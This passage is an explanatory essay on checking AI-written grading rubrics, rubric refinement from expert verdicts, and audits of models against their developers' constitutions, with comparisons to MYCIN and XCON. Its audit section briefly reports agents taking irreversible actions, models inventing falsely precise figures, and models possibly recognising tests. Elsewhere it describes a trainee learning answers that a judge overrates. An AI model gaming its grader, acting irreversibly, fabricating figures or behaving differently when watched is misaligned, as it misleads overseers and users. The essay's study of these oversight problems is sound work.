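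In the table, human-written rubrics led AI-written ones by about two points on both sets of test rubrics, whereas *Rubrics as Rewards* found the two comparable. The test rubrics came from the same annotation projects as the human-written training rubrics, which probably helped the latter. On GPQA-Diamond, which the annotators did not influence, the AI-written rubrics did very slightly better.

One of the paper's examples shows why the new criteria need checking. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is wrong because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The paper nevertheless presents the remark as a good quality that the rubric fails to reward. Comparing two answers brought out the difference, but a chemist would have been needed to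 identify it as a mistake.

The method can't easily supply knowledge that the trainee lacks, either. The instructions require o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If neither version of the trainee mentions dehydration, no new criterion will require it.

Experts also could not read every criterion the system adds. With eight new criteria each time a prompt comes up, and three passes through the prompts, the two training runs would produce about 80,000 criteria, compared with about 49,000 written by the people who prepared the original rubrics.

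### Growing a rubric from fifty cases

Experts can also supply only verdicts and let a model write the rubric. *GrowLoop*, the system for judging how natural a chatbot's replies sound, starts from 50 conversations with four replies each. Three experts rated every reply as fatally flawed, poor or good. A model suggests why they preferred some replies, drafts a rubric and uses it to rate the same replies. It then revises the rubric wherever its ratings differ from the experts'. Over ten rounds, agreement with the experts on the quality of replies without fatal flaws rose from 65.4% to 86.6%.

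In one conversation, a user keeps telling the chatbot to stop engaging. The chatbot replies that it understands and will just keep the user company quietly. The experts gave this the middle rating, but the AI judge gave it the top one, because the rubric assessed length by whether the content was relevant. The system changed the criterion to whether the user had requested the content. With the new version, the judge also gave the right rating to a similar conversation that the researchers wrote with different wording.

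This is close to what Davis did with TEIRESIAS, since each revision starts from a wrong verdict. *GrowLoop* has two further safeguards. A revision must resolve other disagreements of the same type, not just the one that prompted it, and every addition requires a deletion elsewhere. The deletion rule prevents the kind of growth that made XCON hard to change, but it could also remove a criterion that matters only in rare cases.

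The researchers then tested the rubric on 355 pairs of replies from new conversations. It matched the experts' verdict, including ties, on 78% of the pairs, compared with 58% for the best alternatives. If a tie earns half credit, the scores are 87% and 85%, so much of the advantage comes from recognising when two replies are equally good. The judge from *OpenRubrics*, which learned from more general preferences, matched the experts on only 14%. So a rubric developed from a few dozen relevant cases can do much better than one learned from a large amount of less relevant data.

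But *GrowLoop* developed its rubric only from cases where the experts' ratings were unanimous, and they were unanimous on only 51% of 712 replies in the new conversations. For disputed replies, the system requires only that the AI's rating be plausible. That is sensible for evaluation, but in training the rubric would also score the disputed replies, and the trainee would learn from those scores without any expert consensus to support them. The researchers haven't yet trained a model this way, and they have tested only one full cycle of the process.

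### Audits of models against their constitutions

MYCIN executed its rules, but developers have to check whether a trained model follows its specification. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, into 197. An AI auditor then holds long conversations designed to make a model violate them, and a second search targets simpler failures.

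Newer models had much lower violation rates. On Anthropic's document, the rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The remaining failures included irreversible actions by agents and invented figures with false precision. The audit can't show whether the improvement came from training on the documents, better training in general or models recognising that they were being tested.

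An audit of this kind tests the model on the assumption that the text is correct. If a specification required the advice to withhold food, a model that always gave it would have a violation rate of zero. *SpecEval* (2025), which audited 16 models from six developers, also found signs that the exact wording of some statements was at fault. An audit can help locate a bad passage, but someone still has to decide whether to correct the model or the text.

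### Using a small number of experts

Experts can estimate the error rate in a collection of rubrics by checking a random sample of its criteria. If they find 24 errors in 300 criteria, the rate in the whole collection is probably between 5% and 11%, whether it has 10,000 criteria or 900,000. At least two experts should check each sampled criterion, since they may disagree about whether something is an error or a reasonable alternative. They should also check some human-written criteria without knowing which ones humans wrote. MYCIN's evaluators used a similar blind comparison.

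Checking a sample measures the error rate but doesn't remove the errors from the rest of the collection. If 8% of 900,000 criteria were wrong, there would be 72,000 errors, and the experts would have found 24 of them. But each error they find can help locate others. Once a paediatrician has rejected the advice to withhold food, a language model can search every rubric for similar advice. Recognising a mistake that someone has already described is much easier than spotting it unprompted. MYCIN's builders had no comparable way to use one correction to find similar errors.

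Checking the trainee's answers takes more time. In the medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the trainee received about 62,600 prompts, counting repeats. A physician who spent five minutes on just one answer to each would need more than 5,000 hours. In practice, physicians could look only at samples from a few points in training.

Testing the judge would require fresh samples each time, because the trainee keeps changing. GARVAN-ES1's stored cases remained useful because later patients had much the same range of thyroid problems. A trainee learns to write answers that the judge overrates, and these may look nothing like the stored ones. The judge could still grade every stored answer correctly while giving the trainee credit for new, worthless answers.

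Correcting the specification also has less effect than correcting a rule did at Digital, because it doesn't undo what the trainee has already learned. Digital's program could apply a changed rule to the next order. Developers therefore benefit more from finding errors early, ideally before the first training run.

### When the answers are better than the experts'

Expert checks become less useful as models improve. OpenAI showed physicians models' answers to HealthBench conversations and asked them to write their own. The physicians could improve on answers from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models. This suggests that asking a physician for a better answer is no longer a reliable way to find what a good answer is missing. It doesn't mean that the physicians could no longer recognise a dangerous mistake, since their rubrics determined the scores.

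A standard based on agreement with experts can also penalise an answer for being better than theirs. Evaluators marked MYCIN down in three cases where its prescriptions would have worked. They may still have been right to want broader cover before the laboratory results came in, since a doctor can't know in advance which organism will turn up. Their ratings can't show whether they were right. A study of outcomes in many similar patients might, but it would take far longer than a training run.

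In programming, tests can often provide a faster answer. In other subjects, experts may have to check parts of a solution they couldn't have produced themselves. A physician who can't fully assess a treatment plan can still look up a trial it cites and see whether the results support the dose. This method can check what the plan contains, but it can't reveal an omission like the missing fluids in MYCIN's advice on cholera.
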